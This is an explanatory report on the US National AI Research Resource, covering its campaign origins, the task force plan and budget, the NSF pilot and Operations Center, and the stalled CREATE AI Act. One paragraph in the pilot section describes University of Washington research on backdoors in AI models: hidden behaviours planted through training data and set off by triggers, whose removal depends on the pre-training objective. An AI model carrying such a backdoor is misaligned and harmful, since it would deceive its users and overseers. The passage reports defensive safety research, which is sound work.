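# The National AI Research Resource: the campaign for public AI computing in the United States

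## What is the National AI Research Resource, and how did it get into law?

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is a United States programme that gives researchers, teachers and students access to computing power, data, software, AI models and training that few of them could pay for on their own. It is run by the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of the country's university science. A pilot began in January 2024 and, by NSF's count, has included more than 800 research projects and over 25 private-sector partners. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive (2026), and NSF is now turning it into a lasting part of its infrastructure. In September 2026 NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to set up and run an Operations Center, according to Bruch's *Strengthening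 America’s AI Ecosystem* (2026). The NAIRR still has no statute of its own. A bill that would give it one has passed the full House Science Committee, according to the committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (June 2026), but Congress has not enacted it.

Much of the argument over the NAIRR concerns compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models. Training means feeding a model examples, often millions of them, and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Specialised chips do this work, and a large model needs many of them at once. Cloud computing means renting such chips, along with storage, over the internet from a company that owns the data centre. A laboratory that uses the cloud does not have to build its own computing facility, but it pays for every hour of use.

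Authorizing a programme is also different from funding it. Congress authorizes a programme in one law, which creates or permits it and may cap its spending. It appropriates the money in another, usually a year at a time. A programme can be authorized but not funded, in which case it exists only in law.

### The Stanford campaign

The campaign began at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), under its co-directors Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist, and John Etchemendy, a former Stanford provost. Their *We Need a National Vision for AI* (October 2019), published by HAI, asked the federal government for at least $120 billion over ten years, with $7 billion a year for research, $3 billion for education and $2 billion for entrepreneurship. It mentioned a "National Research Cloud" in half a sentence under research and gave it no separate budget. In *Stanford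 professor Fei-Fei on how a national research cloud would boost AI*, Li later put the cloud's cost at between $1 billion and $10 billion a year for ten years.

On 28 March 2020, Li and Etchemendy devoted a whole piece, Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource* (2020), to the request that had earlier taken up half a sentence. They argued that academics lacked the compute and large datasets that advanced AI research requires, and that a handful of companies had both. Their example was Meena, a chatbot that Google had announced earlier that year. Training it had taken nearly $1.5 million worth of computing, which they said was more than most corporations could afford, let alone a university laboratory.

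Meena was expensive even for its time, but it reflected a real trend. In *The Call for a National Research Cloud and the Competition Over Compute*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, William Crumpler cited an estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, growing 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Had it kept pace with Moore's law, the rule of thumb for how fast chips improve, it would have grown about sevenfold. Crumpler acknowledged that cloud prices were falling but said demand was rising far faster.

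Li and Etchemendy first wanted a task force from academia, government and industry to establish the cloud. It would then offer academics affordable high-end computing, large government datasets in a secure environment, and experts to help them use both. For the data, they had in mind records from Medicare, the military health programme TRICARE and the Veterans Administration, with privacy protections, as well as government weather data for forecasting crop yields and storms. Etchemendy argued for spreading access partly on geographical grounds. At a college in a state like Kansas, he said in Axios' *Stanford experts call for national resource for AI research*, "there's no way for you to do this research now."

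Behind the post stood a joint letter to the President and Congress, and accounts of what happened to it conflict. Li and Etchemendy wrote that HAI had organised the presidents and provosts of 22 leading universities to sign it, in an effort that began in 2019. They had now decided to hold it back, because university leaders had a pandemic to deal with. Yet VentureBeat reported in June 2020 that the universities had sent the letter "last year", and Crumpler too wrote of it as submitted. Potomac Officers Club's *Stanford Proposes Creation of National AI Research Cloud*, which relays a report by the trade outlet MeriTalk, likewise describes a letter to the White House and Congress from senior officers of 22 unnamed universities. Martin (2022), in *Stanford University Asks Govt to Create Joint Research Cloud*, quotes from a letter to Congress and President Trump. (Trump was out of office in 2022,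 so the letter must be older than the date on that article.)

VentureBeat's date is almost certainly wrong. Li and Etchemendy, who organised the letter, described it in late March 2020 as not yet issued. The letter Crumpler summarises also cites the cost of training Meena, which Google announced only in 2020. But Crumpler and Martin both report material that is not in the March post, so they must have seen some text of the letter. Most likely, HAI began gathering signatures in 2019 and postponed the formal letter in March 2020, but its text became public at about that time. Stanford HAI's *How to Build a National AI Research Resource* (2021) is consistent with this, as it dates the institute's request to the government to "early 2020". It is unclear whether anyone ever formally delivered a signed copy.

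The letter was somewhat more specific about procedure than the post. It called on the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to set up a bipartisan task force, which would rank academics' computing needs, identify useful datasets and plan a five-year expansion. Its proposed model was the research facilities of federal bodies such as the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health.

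### From proposal to bill

The idea quickly won the support of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a federal advisory body led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. In its *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), also published in March, the commission urged Congress to set up a task force and to "authorize and appropriate" $25 million for the first year of a five-year pilot. The commissioners saw the United States in a strategic competition over AI, and they believed that its universities were weakening as professors and graduate students left for industry. They put the cost of a leading-edge model at tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars, which was less than in the Meena example but still out of reach for most academics. They preferred a partnership with companies to a government-run data centre because they wanted to avoid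 the centre's start-up costs.

In a footnote, the commissioners credited the 22 universities with "a similar proposal" and cited HAI's March post by its original title, which began "National Research Cloud". The name used in the commission's report, National AI Research Resource, became the lasting one, and HAI has since changed the post's title to match.

On 4 June 2020, Representatives Anna Eshoo of California and Mikie Sherrill of New Jersey, both Democrats, and Anthony Gonzalez, an Ohio Republican, introduced the *National AI Research Resource Task Force Act of 2020* in the House. Senators Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, introduced the Senate companion the same day. The bill's definition of the resource draws heavily on the commission's report, which describes a system that would give researchers and students "access to compute resources, co-located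 with" government data, educational tools and user support. The definition repeats the quoted phrase and most of what follows it. The sponsors did not take up the pilot or the $25 million.

At the end of June more than 20 universities, companies and non-profit groups endorsed the bill. MeriTalk listed nine universities, including Stanford, Ohio State, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon. The universities clearly stood to gain. Etchemendy said a research cloud would let all colleges provide the research and teaching the country needed, and VentureBeat wrote that the pandemic was about to squeeze university budgets. Portman's main concern was China, which he described as "focused on toppling the United States' leadership in AI", though he also spoke of giving any American with talent in computer science the means to pursue good ideas.

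The companies' reasons for supporting the resource are less clear. Data Center Dynamics' *Big tech and major research institutes back US national AI cloud initiative* lists Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among the supporters. OpenAI had faced the problem itself. Crumpler noted that it opened a for-profit arm in 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft after concluding that it could not otherwise compete with companies like Google. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, told The Washington Times in 2020 that the resource would speed up American progress by giving academics the cloud computing that large experiments require.

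The technology companies that backed the platform could also become its paid suppliers. Data Center Dynamics expected it to run on commercial clouds rather than the government laboratories and supercomputers that federal programmes usually used, and noted that the task force and Congress would settle how to pay the providers. According to RTInsights' *Tech Giants Back National Research Cloud*, the Stanford proposers believed that only commercial clouds were large enough. AWS, Google, IBM and Microsoft all sold cloud computing, and Nvidia sold the chips. The NSCAI's members also included Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Andrew Moore of Google and Andrew Jassy, then the head of AWS. None of this shows that the companies backed the platform in order to make sales.

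The companies offered less on data. The Washington Times suggested that a research cloud would open their own datasets to outsiders, and asked Google whether it would contribute its records of smartphone users' movements. Google declined to answer. The bill would not have required Google to contribute those records, because the definition covers only publicly available datasets. The newspaper also objected that a central research hub would be an attractive target for foreign intelligence services. The bill left the task force to assess the security requirements.

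### What Congress enacted

The House bill died in the Science Committee, as LegiScan's *National AI Research Resource Task Force Act of 2020* (2020) records. But in the same week as the endorsements, the House Armed Services Committee adopted the bill's contents as part of an amendment to its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, as Nextgov's *Congress Inches Closer to Creating a National Cloud for AI Research* (2020) reports. That act sets military policy and spending limits, and legislators often attach unrelated measures to it because Congress passes one every year. In the final version, the task force became one section of the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, a broader set of provisions on federal AI research inside the defence law. Congress passed the defence bill in December. President Trump vetoed it over other matters, and Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021.

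HAI counted this as the success of its own initiative, with some justice, since it had asked for a task force. The Computing Community Consortium, which speaks for academic computer scientists, also claims significant input into the Act. It had gathered more than 100 researchers in 2018 and 2019 to write a plan for AI research. Senator Heinrich's office, in *Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation to Expand Access*, divides the credit between HAI and the NSCAI. That seems about right, since HAI ran the public campaign and the commission supplied much of the wording.

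The text that became law, now in the U.S. Code, is more cautious than the commission's proposal and slower than the June bill.

| | NSCAI proposal, March 2020 | House bill, June 2020 | Law, January 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $25 million for the first year | None | None |
| Pilot | Five years | None | None |
| Final plan due | 180 days after enactment | 9 months after the members' appointment | 18 months after the members' appointment |

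Congress kept the bill's 12-member Task Force, with four members each from government, universities and private organisations, and the directors of OSTP and NSF (or their designees) as co-chairs. It removed the research agencies of the Defense Department and the intelligence community from the list of bodies that the Task Force had to consult, and added the Justice Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Health and Human Services, and civil and disability rights organisations. The Task Force also had to assess civil rights requirements, whereas the bill had mentioned only privacy and civil liberties.

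The Act defined the NAIRR so that the Task Force would know what to study, but did not create it. The Task Force's first duty was to investigate the "feasibility and advisability" of such a resource, which left open whether the country should have one. Its second was to write a roadmap covering the resource's goals, ownership, governance, technical capabilities, security and funding. The law required the roadmap whatever the members concluded about advisability, so the inquiry leaned towards building. But the Task Force would cease to exist 90 days after its final report, and Congress directed no agency to carry out the roadmap. By contrast, the next provision in the Code told the director of NSF to establish a programme of awards for a network of AI research institutes, subject to appropriations.

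OSTP and NSF announced the Task Force on 10 June 2021 (The White House, *The Biden Administration Launches the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force*, 2021), about six weeks after the legal deadline for appointing its members. Fei-Fei Li was one of its twelve members.

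## What did the 2023 plan call for, and how much of it has been built?

In its final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), the NAIRR Task Force found the resource feasible and advisable, and proposed building it for about $2.6 billion over six years. Nearly four years later, NSF has set up most of the administrative structure and a working service, but it has not built the large supply of new computing that accounted for most of the budget.

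### The Task Force's design

The members set four goals: to spur innovation, increase the diversity of talent in AI, expand capacity and advance trustworthy AI. They wanted the NAIRR to serve researchers, teachers and students at American universities, non-profit organisations and government bodies. Small companies would qualify if they had won federal small-business research grants. Other companies could use the resource only in small amounts, for research in the public interest. A basic allocation would be free, and users who needed more could buy it.

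The members divided the work of running the NAIRR among several bodies. A single agency would have offered clear lines of responsibility, but they feared it would look after its own mission and neglect researchers whom other agencies funded. A Steering Committee of senior officials from several agencies would set the strategy and choose the resources. One agency, the "administrative home", would house an office of eight to ten federal staff and pay for the Operating Entity, an independent organisation that would run the NAIRR day to day. Most members wanted NSF to be the home agency. At least 18 resource providers, among them universities, national laboratories and companies, would supply the computers, data and training. The Operating Entity would join these into one service with a single portal, but would not run all of the hardware itself.

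The plan called for two zones. NAIRR-Open would resemble existing academic supercomputing networks, with a single log-in and few barriers. NAIRR-Secure would keep sensitive material, such as health records, in closed systems that only vetted researchers with approved projects could use. The Task Force expected sensitive data to arrive later than open data because of the legal work it requires.

The Task Force also distinguished between capacity, the ability to serve many users, and capability, the ability to train the most demanding models. Its initial capacity target was 48 to 60 million hours on computers with four GPUs each (GPUs are the chips that do most AI work). That would give 50,000 people 1,000 hours each. Alternatively, it would give 25,000 people 1,000 hours each and let up to 40 teams a year work on problems on the scale of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. These figures imply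 that one large project uses about 625,000 hours, as much as 625 ordinary users. The finished system would have three times the initial capacity. For capability, the Task Force asked for at least one machine that could train a model with a trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

They planned four phases. Congress would first authorize and fund the NAIRR, and the home agency would choose an Operating Entity within a year. The Operating Entity would then hire staff, build the portal and connect the first providers. Researchers would get a basic service no later than 21 months after the launch, and steady operation would follow by the fourth year. (Elsewhere the members put full capacity near the end of the second year, which is hard to square with their plan to buy only a third of the resources every two years.)

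The Task Force also proposed a pilot in which agencies could open existing supercomputers and datasets to AI researchers while the full system was being built. They would wind down the pilot once the NAIRR was fully operational.

### The budget

Most of the money, $2.25 billion, would go to the resource providers in three rounds of $750 million, one every two years. Each round would pay for resources with a six-year life, so a third of the system could be renewed every two years. The Operating Entity would cost $70 million in its first year and $60 million in each of the next five, or $370 million in total, although the Task Force also gave a range of $55 million to $65 million a year. Outside evaluation would cost $5 million a year, or $30 million over the six years. These sums add up to $2.65 billion, which the Task Force stated as about $2.6 billion.

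The Task Force based its rough estimate on one agency's spending on advanced computing between 2016 and 2021. It calculated that meeting demand in those years would have cost just over $1 billion for about 19,000 users, or some $53,000 per user. At that rate, $2.25 billion would serve about 42,000 people, far fewer than the target of 150,000 for the finished system. The budget would be enough for 150,000 only if computing became much cheaper or the typical user needed much less of it.

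It was also politically demanding, because Congress would have to fund the home agency's operations, give several other agencies separate money for computing, and keep doing both.

### The pilot

Congress did not provide the money, and a pilot intended as a stopgap became the programme. President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 gave NSF 90 days to launch the pilot. NSF brought agencies, universities and companies together on 7 November to start designing it, and launched it on 24 January 2024, four days before the deadline. It was planned as a two-year "proof of concept", according to FedScoop's *National Science Foundation rolls out NAIRR pilot with industry, agency support*. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, who had advised the Task Force, told TIME that the pilot was welcome but insufficient without a law and full funding.

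Eleven federal agencies, including NSF, and 25 companies and non-profit groups contributed at the start. The Department of Energy offered time on its Summit supercomputer and on experimental AI chips at Argonne National Laboratory. NSF opened academic supercomputers it already supported, including Delta in Illinois and Frontera in Texas, according to its *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. NASA and the weather agency NOAA supplied datasets.

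Nvidia pledged $30 million, including $24 million in computing on its cloud platform, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. Most of the other contributions were far smaller. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts, and up to $250,000 for historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions. Anthropic gave ten researchers working on climate-related projects access to its Claude model. Vocareum, an education company, contributed $2.4 million in classroom tools for 20,000 students.

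Contributions with a stated dollar value on NSF's current list of partners total about $57 million, including $50 million from Nvidia and Microsoft. Nearly all of that is credits, services and staff time rather than cash. The total excludes contributions with no stated value, such as a million GPU-hours of cloud time. Agencies were expected to contribute tens of millions of dollars over the two years, about as much as the companies, according to Fierce Sensors' *NAIRR pilot gets $30M from Nvidia, $20M from Azure*.

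CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the pilot's machines together matched roughly 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and that projects could draw on about 3.3 million hours of GPU or node time (a node is one computer in a cluster). Those hours are around 6 or 7 percent of the Task Force's initial target, though the units do not match exactly. CSET noted that only part of Delta was open to users, so they could get less than the machines' combined power. Partners including the cloud company Voltage Park have since added computing.

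### Applying for time

Researchers apply with a project description of up to three pages and justify the amount of computing they request. Staff from the participating centres review the applications. The NAIRR Pilot's first call emphasised projects on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Axios (2024) reported that NSF expected to start with 25 to 50 projects, and NSF announced 35 in May 2024. According to NCSA, the Illinois centre that runs Delta, 27 of these used NSF-funded machines and eight used Energy Department systems. The first projects therefore all ran on public computers, although companies had also pledged resources.

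Applications have been open continuously since 6 May 2024. Proposals that arrive by the 15th of a month receive a decision by the end of that month, and awards last twelve months, according to ALCF's *NAIRR Program*. The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that if the requested machine is full, staff move the project to another with room. Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025) describes a separate track for teachers.

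One project that followed this route, at the University of Washington, studied backdoors in AI models. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, often planted by tampering with the training data, that appears only when the model meets a particular trigger. The researchers found that how successfully a backdoor can be removed depends on the objective used in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. Anyone trying to repair a suspect model therefore needs to know how it was trained. Comparing objectives generally means training several models, so even a laboratory that never builds a leading model can need a lot of computing for this kind of safety research.

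In April 2025, Katie Antypas, who then directed the NSF office in charge of the pilot, reported more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects in *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas 2025). That is about 1.7 requests for every approval, although some requests may still have been under review. The count also leaves out shortages that staff handled by moving a project to a different machine. Yet only 80 percent of the partners' resources were in use, so part of the difficulty was evidently in matching researchers with suitable resources. Antypas named intensive coordination as one of the first year's main lessons.

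By then 266 projects had resources from agencies and 172 had resources from industry, and some had both. The largest computing awards came from industry and the Energy Department. A University of Michigan group, for example, built chemistry models with a 40-GPU Nvidia cluster and 200,000 GPU-hours on the Polaris supercomputer, according to Blockchain News. The Polaris time is about a twelfth of what a project on the scale of GPT-3 would need, by the Task Force's arithmetic. Antypas suggested that the largest projects might need consortia.

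The programme has grown steadily, although NSF has not always counted the same thing:

| Date | Supported so far | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 35 projects | |
| April 2025 | 350 approved projects | 42 states |
| September 2025 | Over 400 research teams and educators | 48 states |
| Early 2026 | Over 600 research teams and 6,000 students | 50 states |
| September 2026 | Over 800 research projects | Nationwide |

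For the last date, Bruch gives about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states. This is compatible with NSF's figure because Bruch's count includes educators. The NAIRR reaches thousands of people, but the Task Force wanted it to reach 50,000 at the outset.

The spread across states shows little about which kinds of institution benefit. The projects that Antypas highlighted came from the University of Washington, Iowa State, the University of Utah and Carnegie Mellon, all established research universities. Researchers also had funding from 11 agencies and from foundations and non-profit groups. Many users were therefore scientists who had already won grants. They may well have lacked computing, but they were not the newcomers to AI research whom the Task Force most wanted to reach. The classroom programme probably does more for those newcomers.

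### A new administration and the Operations Center

When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's executive order, but NSF kept the pilot going. In its budget request for fiscal year 2026, NSF promised to continue it as a proof of concept for a "potential" full NAIRR. In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which recommended a lean and sustainable organisation to run the resource.

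The programme's stated aims changed. By April 2025 NSF had replaced the goal of increasing diversity with one of expanding the workforce, and by September it had replaced "trustworthy AI" with "interpretability, security, and trust". The Task Force had made diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility one of the Operating Entity's five main responsibilities, but it is not among NSF's three headline duties for the new Operations Center. In 2025 NSF also terminated grants that the administration considered too focused on diversity, including some on deepfake detection, Government Executive reported. The new wording probably helped the NAIRR survive. The pilot's reliance on donated services and existing machines probably helped too, because it left little separate spending to cut.

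In September 2025 NSF published *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), which invited bids to run the programme. The winner would build a unified portal, coordinate the resource providers, support users and gradually take over the pilot's operations. It could not use the money to buy or operate the main computers, do research or hold competitions for new resources. NSF would review its performance after 24 months and might renew the award for another five years.

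The San Diego Supercomputer Center won in September 2026, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as its partner. Dan Stanzione, who directs the Texas centre, had served on the Task Force. The winning team plans to base the portal on software the Texas centre already uses, and will convene a forum for users to shape the service.

The $35 million award over five years comes to $7 million a year, about an eighth of the $60 million a year that the Task Force planned for operations. The Task Force set aside $10 million a year for the portal and technical integration alone, and another $15 million for training and user support. The comparison is slightly unfair to NSF, because other teams with their own funding still do some of the pilot's work, and because the Task Force budgeted for a far larger system. A small Operations Center may be adequate for the current NAIRR, but it could hardly run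 the planned one.

### What exists and what it has cost

| Part of the plan | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Steering Committee and federal office | In place, with the office at NSF |
| Operating Entity | In place as the Operations Center, on a much smaller budget |
| Open zone, portal and applications | Working since 2024; a new portal is to come |
| Secure zone | Partial: the National Institutes of Health and the Energy Department lead exploratory work |
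| Shared data | Partial: agencies and companies contribute datasets |
| Computing for many users | Partial: existing machines and donated cloud time |
| Machine for trillion-parameter training | No dedicated NAIRR machine |
| $750 million for new resources every two years | Missing |
| Authorizing law | Missing |

The Operations Center arrived more than two and a half years later than the plan's timetable implied, but the most important gap is in computing. A large NSF supercomputer in Texas, part of a facility costing about $457 million, may narrow that gap. Antypas expected the facility to begin operating in fiscal year 2027, and Stanzione said it would provide the computing that NAIRR users need "for discovery at scale". But NAIRR users will share it with scientists from every other field.

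NSF is also paying for related programmes. In August 2026 it launched the $100 million State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs programme (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). The hubs will employ specialists to help researchers use AI systems, train teachers and connect local projects with computing. NSF encourages the hubs to connect to the NAIRR so they can share resources when local capacity runs short. A month earlier, NSF had announced over $80 million for scientific data infrastructure and up to $100 million for datasets ready for use in AI. This spending may fill some of the gaps in the plan, especially in data, but it is not part of the NAIRR's budget.

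NSF's total spending on the NAIRR is hard to isolate because the pilot shares computers and staff with the rest of American science. The budget of the responsible office provides a rough ceiling. That office invested about $245 million in fiscal year 2024, according to Antypas, and NSF (2026) put its awards for 2025 at $249 million. These sums cover all the office's work on supercomputers, networks, software and training, so the NAIRR's share must be much lower. Even the full amount would fall well short of the $375 million a year that the Task Force wanted for resources alone. The forecast of tens of millions of dollars from agencies for the pilot, plus $35 million for the Operations Center, suggests a federal commitment of perhaps $50 million to $130 million, at most about a twentieth of the planned $2.6 billion.

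Future funding is uncertain too. In April 2026 the White House asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by 54.7 percent, according to Harvard's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026). The reduced budget would still include $655 million for AI, according to NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026). Congress need not accept either figure, but NSF has made continued funding for the Operations Center conditional on the money being available.

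## Why has Congress not made it permanent?

The CREATE AI Act would give the NAIRR its own statute. Committees approved versions of the bill in two successive Congresses with bipartisan support, but Congress has not enacted it. The bill has met little open opposition. It has probably stalled because congressional leaders never treated it as urgent, and it became less urgent once NSF was running the programme without a statute.

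### Two attempts

Members of both parties introduced the first versions of the CREATE AI Act in July 2023, six months after the Task Force published its plan. Anna Eshoo, who had sponsored the 2020 task force bill, led the effort in the House, and Martin Heinrich led it in the Senate. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the Senate version on 31 July 2024 and replaced its whole text, as the reported *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (2023) shows. The House Science Committee approved the House version on 11 September. Neither version received a floor vote before that Congress ended on 3 January 2025, so both lapsed.

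Eshoo retired, and in March 2025 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced *H.R. 2385* (2025). *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025), from the Computing Research Association, which represents academic and industrial computing researchers, describes the bill as similar to the earlier version. The bill then waited 15 months for a committee vote. In April 2026, Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced the Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026), S. 4441, with Heinrich and two other senators. By mid-June the Senate bill had gone no further, according to AIP's *CREATE AI Act of 2026* (2026).

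On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee approved H.R. 2385 by 29 votes to none. The committee's record shows that it approved ten bills at that session and none drew more than one vote against, so the unanimous vote is weaker evidence of enthusiasm than it seems. LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025) listed no further action by early September. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

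### How the texts differ

Obernolte also included the NAIRR in a much larger proposal, a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. About 25 of its 269 pages cover the NAIRR. Three weeks later the House Science Committee replaced the original text of H.R. 2385 with Obernolte's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026). The four texts would create different programmes.

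| | House bill, March 2025 | Senate bill, April 2026 | Great American draft, June 2026 | House substitute, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline to establish the NAIRR | One year | One year | One year | None; depends on the pilot's success |
| Purposes | Innovation, access, research capacity, testing of AI systems | AI research, workforce skills | As in the 2025 House bill, with access for small businesses added | AI research, workforce skills, research capacity |
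| Oversight | Subcommittee chaired by OSTP, plus an NSF office | One NSF office | Subcommittee chaired by OSTP, plus a management office | NSF's director, with an existing interagency committee |
| Outside operator | Required | Optional | Required | Optional |
| Computing reserved for safety and related work | "Significant percentage" | None | "Significant percentage" | None |
| Eligible companies | Small businesses with federal funding | Small businesses with federal funding | Companies under seven years old with fewer than 500 employees, and designated start-ups | Small businesses with federal funding |

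All four texts provide for a free tier of access and permit charges for some further use.

The 2025 House bill is the closest to the Task Force's design, with its interagency steering body and separate Operating Entity, but its purposes differ from those of the 2023 bills. As introduced, the 2023 bills aimed at safe, reliable and trustworthy AI, and at better access for groups historically underrepresented in science and technology. Neither phrase appears in the 2025 bill's purposes, the first of which is to spur innovation and "propel the strategic development" of AI capabilities.

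The Senate bill has a simpler structure and would, in effect, write the existing arrangement into law. It would place the NAIRR in a single office within the part of NSF that already runs it. That office could delegate tasks to outside organisations through a competition, much as NSF has done with the Operations Center.

The House substitute mostly follows the Senate bill. Two of its three purposes match the Senate's word for word, and it omits the steering subcommittee. It keeps the 2025 House bill's aim of expanding research capacity and its long list of duties for an operator, if NSF appoints one. Unlike the other texts, it says that NSF's director would not have to establish the NAIRR until the director had determined that the pilot was successful. NSF has already paid for an organisation to succeed the pilot, so the current leadership would probably make that finding. But the clause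 has no deadline, so a director who disliked the programme could put it off indefinitely.

### The share for safety research

The 2025 House bill would have guaranteed a "significant percentage" of each year's computing to projects mainly about privacy, ethics, safety, security, risk mitigation or trustworthiness, and given those projects priority whenever demand exceeded supply. The guarantee was loose because the bill did not define "significant" and also let projects qualify through any other topic that showed them to be in the public interest, which might cover most medical or climate research. The Great American draft narrowed the named topics to the safety and security of AI systems but kept the public-interest clause.

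The Senate bill and the House substitute reserve nothing for safety research, and neither lists testing AI systems among its purposes. Safety researchers would therefore lose their weak legal claim to computing. NSF could still favour their work, as it did in the pilot's first call for projects, but whoever led the agency would decide.

The substitute retains some protections that the Senate bill lacks. NSF would have to review the NAIRR's resources for concerns about ethics, privacy, security, safety and civil rights, and any operator would have to train new users in those subjects. The 2025 House bill also required a process for auditing the research itself.

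### Foreign ties and open software

Both 2026 versions of the CREATE AI Act include research security rules, but they exclude different groups. The Senate bill would exclude anyone who works for, or has authority to act for, the government of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The substitute would exclude any institution that operates within a "foreign country of concern". Read literally, this could shut out an American university with a campus in China, including researchers who have nothing to do with that campus. The substitute would also restrict the NAIRR's staff to American citizens, nationals and lawful permanent residents.

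The Senate bill encourages open-source release of software developed with the NAIRR's resources and of the software that runs the service. The substitute covered only resources developed to administer the NAIRR. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, then won a voice vote for an *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), which extended the clause to contributed resources and added a preference for tools that work across platforms. Cloud companies that donate proprietary services might not welcome this, but the clause calls only for guidelines, and only "to the extent practicable".

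### What a statute would add

NSF runs the NAIRR under its general powers, so it can shrink or end it without asking Congress. A statute would require NSF to provide the resource. This requirement is clearest in the Senate bill, which has a firm deadline. A statute would also specify who may use the resource and require public annual reports.

Some of the gains are financial. Federal agencies must normally pay money they collect into the Treasury. The Senate bill would let NSF keep the fees that NAIRR users pay and spend them on the programme without a new appropriation. The House substitute would also let NSF keep the fees, and would expressly authorize the agencies on the interagency committee to contribute resources or money. Many agencies already contribute to the pilot, but a clear legal basis would matter more if Congress wanted them to share the cost of a larger system, as the Task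 Force proposed. The Great American draft would let the NAIRR accept cash, services and property from companies.

None of the three 2026 texts authorizes a particular sum or appropriates any money. If Congress passed either version of the CREATE AI Act and left NSF's budget alone, researchers would have much the same computing as before. Congress could also give NSF money for the NAIRR without passing the Act. A statute would still help supporters in budget negotiations, because an agency can more easily defend a programme that the law requires it to run.

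The White House has sought to cut NSF's budget two years in a row. For fiscal year 2026 it requested about $3.9 billion, a cut of 57 percent, but Congress appropriated about $8.75 billion, only slightly less than the $9.06 billion of the year before. The White House has requested another cut for 2027, under which AI would receive about a sixth of the reduced budget and fare better than most of NSF's work. Even so, a large new computing programme would be hard to fit into a budget of that size.

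### Explanations for the delay

Congressional leaders do not appear to have explained publicly why the bill has not advanced, so the usual explanations are inferences, and the record supports some better than others.

Cost is an obvious possible reason, since the Task Force's estimate was $2.6 billion, but the bills don't commit Congress to spending any of that. Some evidence suggests that the House Science Committee was wary of spending. Another bill at the June session included $20 million for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Obernolte proposed raising this to $100 million in an *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), then withdrew the proposal. The Great American draft would give the same centre $100 million, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), but specifies no amount for the NAIRR. Leaving money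 out of the CREATE AI Act probably made it easier to pass in committee, but it also made the Act less valuable and gave its supporters less reason to push for it.

Diversity provisions may have lost the 2023 bills some Republican support, but they can hardly explain the delay since then. The 2025 House bill calls for outreach to "increase participation in STEM fields" without naming any group, and the Senate bill has no such clause. Committee members still disagree about diversity provisions. At the June session, Foushee also proposed an amendment to a separate bill on AI education that would have written into law ExpandAI, an NSF programme that builds up AI research at minority-serving institutions. The amendment failed on a recorded vote.

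The administration's attitude is harder to judge. When H.R. 2385 was introduced in 2025, the Computing Research Association warned that the political climate in Washington, and the Trump administration in particular, posed new challenges. The administration has since backed the NAIRR in its AI Action Plan and does not seem hostile to the programme, though its budget requests leave little room for expansion. Congress rejected nearly all of the proposed cut to NSF's 2026 budget, so general hostility to NSF does not convincingly explain the lack of a permanent programme either.

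A better explanation is that the bills were a low priority for floor time. In both Congresses, the committees voted in the summer or early autumn of an election year, leaving only months for everything else, but a bill like this can pass quickly. House leaders can bring up uncontroversial measures under a procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes and requires a two-thirds majority. The Senate often passes such bills by unanimous consent, which takes almost no time but lets a single senator object. H.R. 2385 had 26 Democratic sponsors and nine Republican ones, according to LegiScan, and that imbalance may have made it less attractive to the Republicans who control the House schedule. The House Science Committee's page lists respectable but few endorsers: the engineers' association IEEE-USA, the non-profit SeedAI and a technology trade group.

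Bundling the NAIRR with more disputed measures is a further risk. According to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, the Great American draft would bar states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but would not affect their general laws or their rules on how people use AI. It would also impose audits on the developers of the most advanced models. Axios expected the draft to struggle, partly because the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies. Even the draft's NAIRR section would widen the programme's purpose, since young companies could qualify without ever having won federal funding, including some that can already afford all the computing they need.

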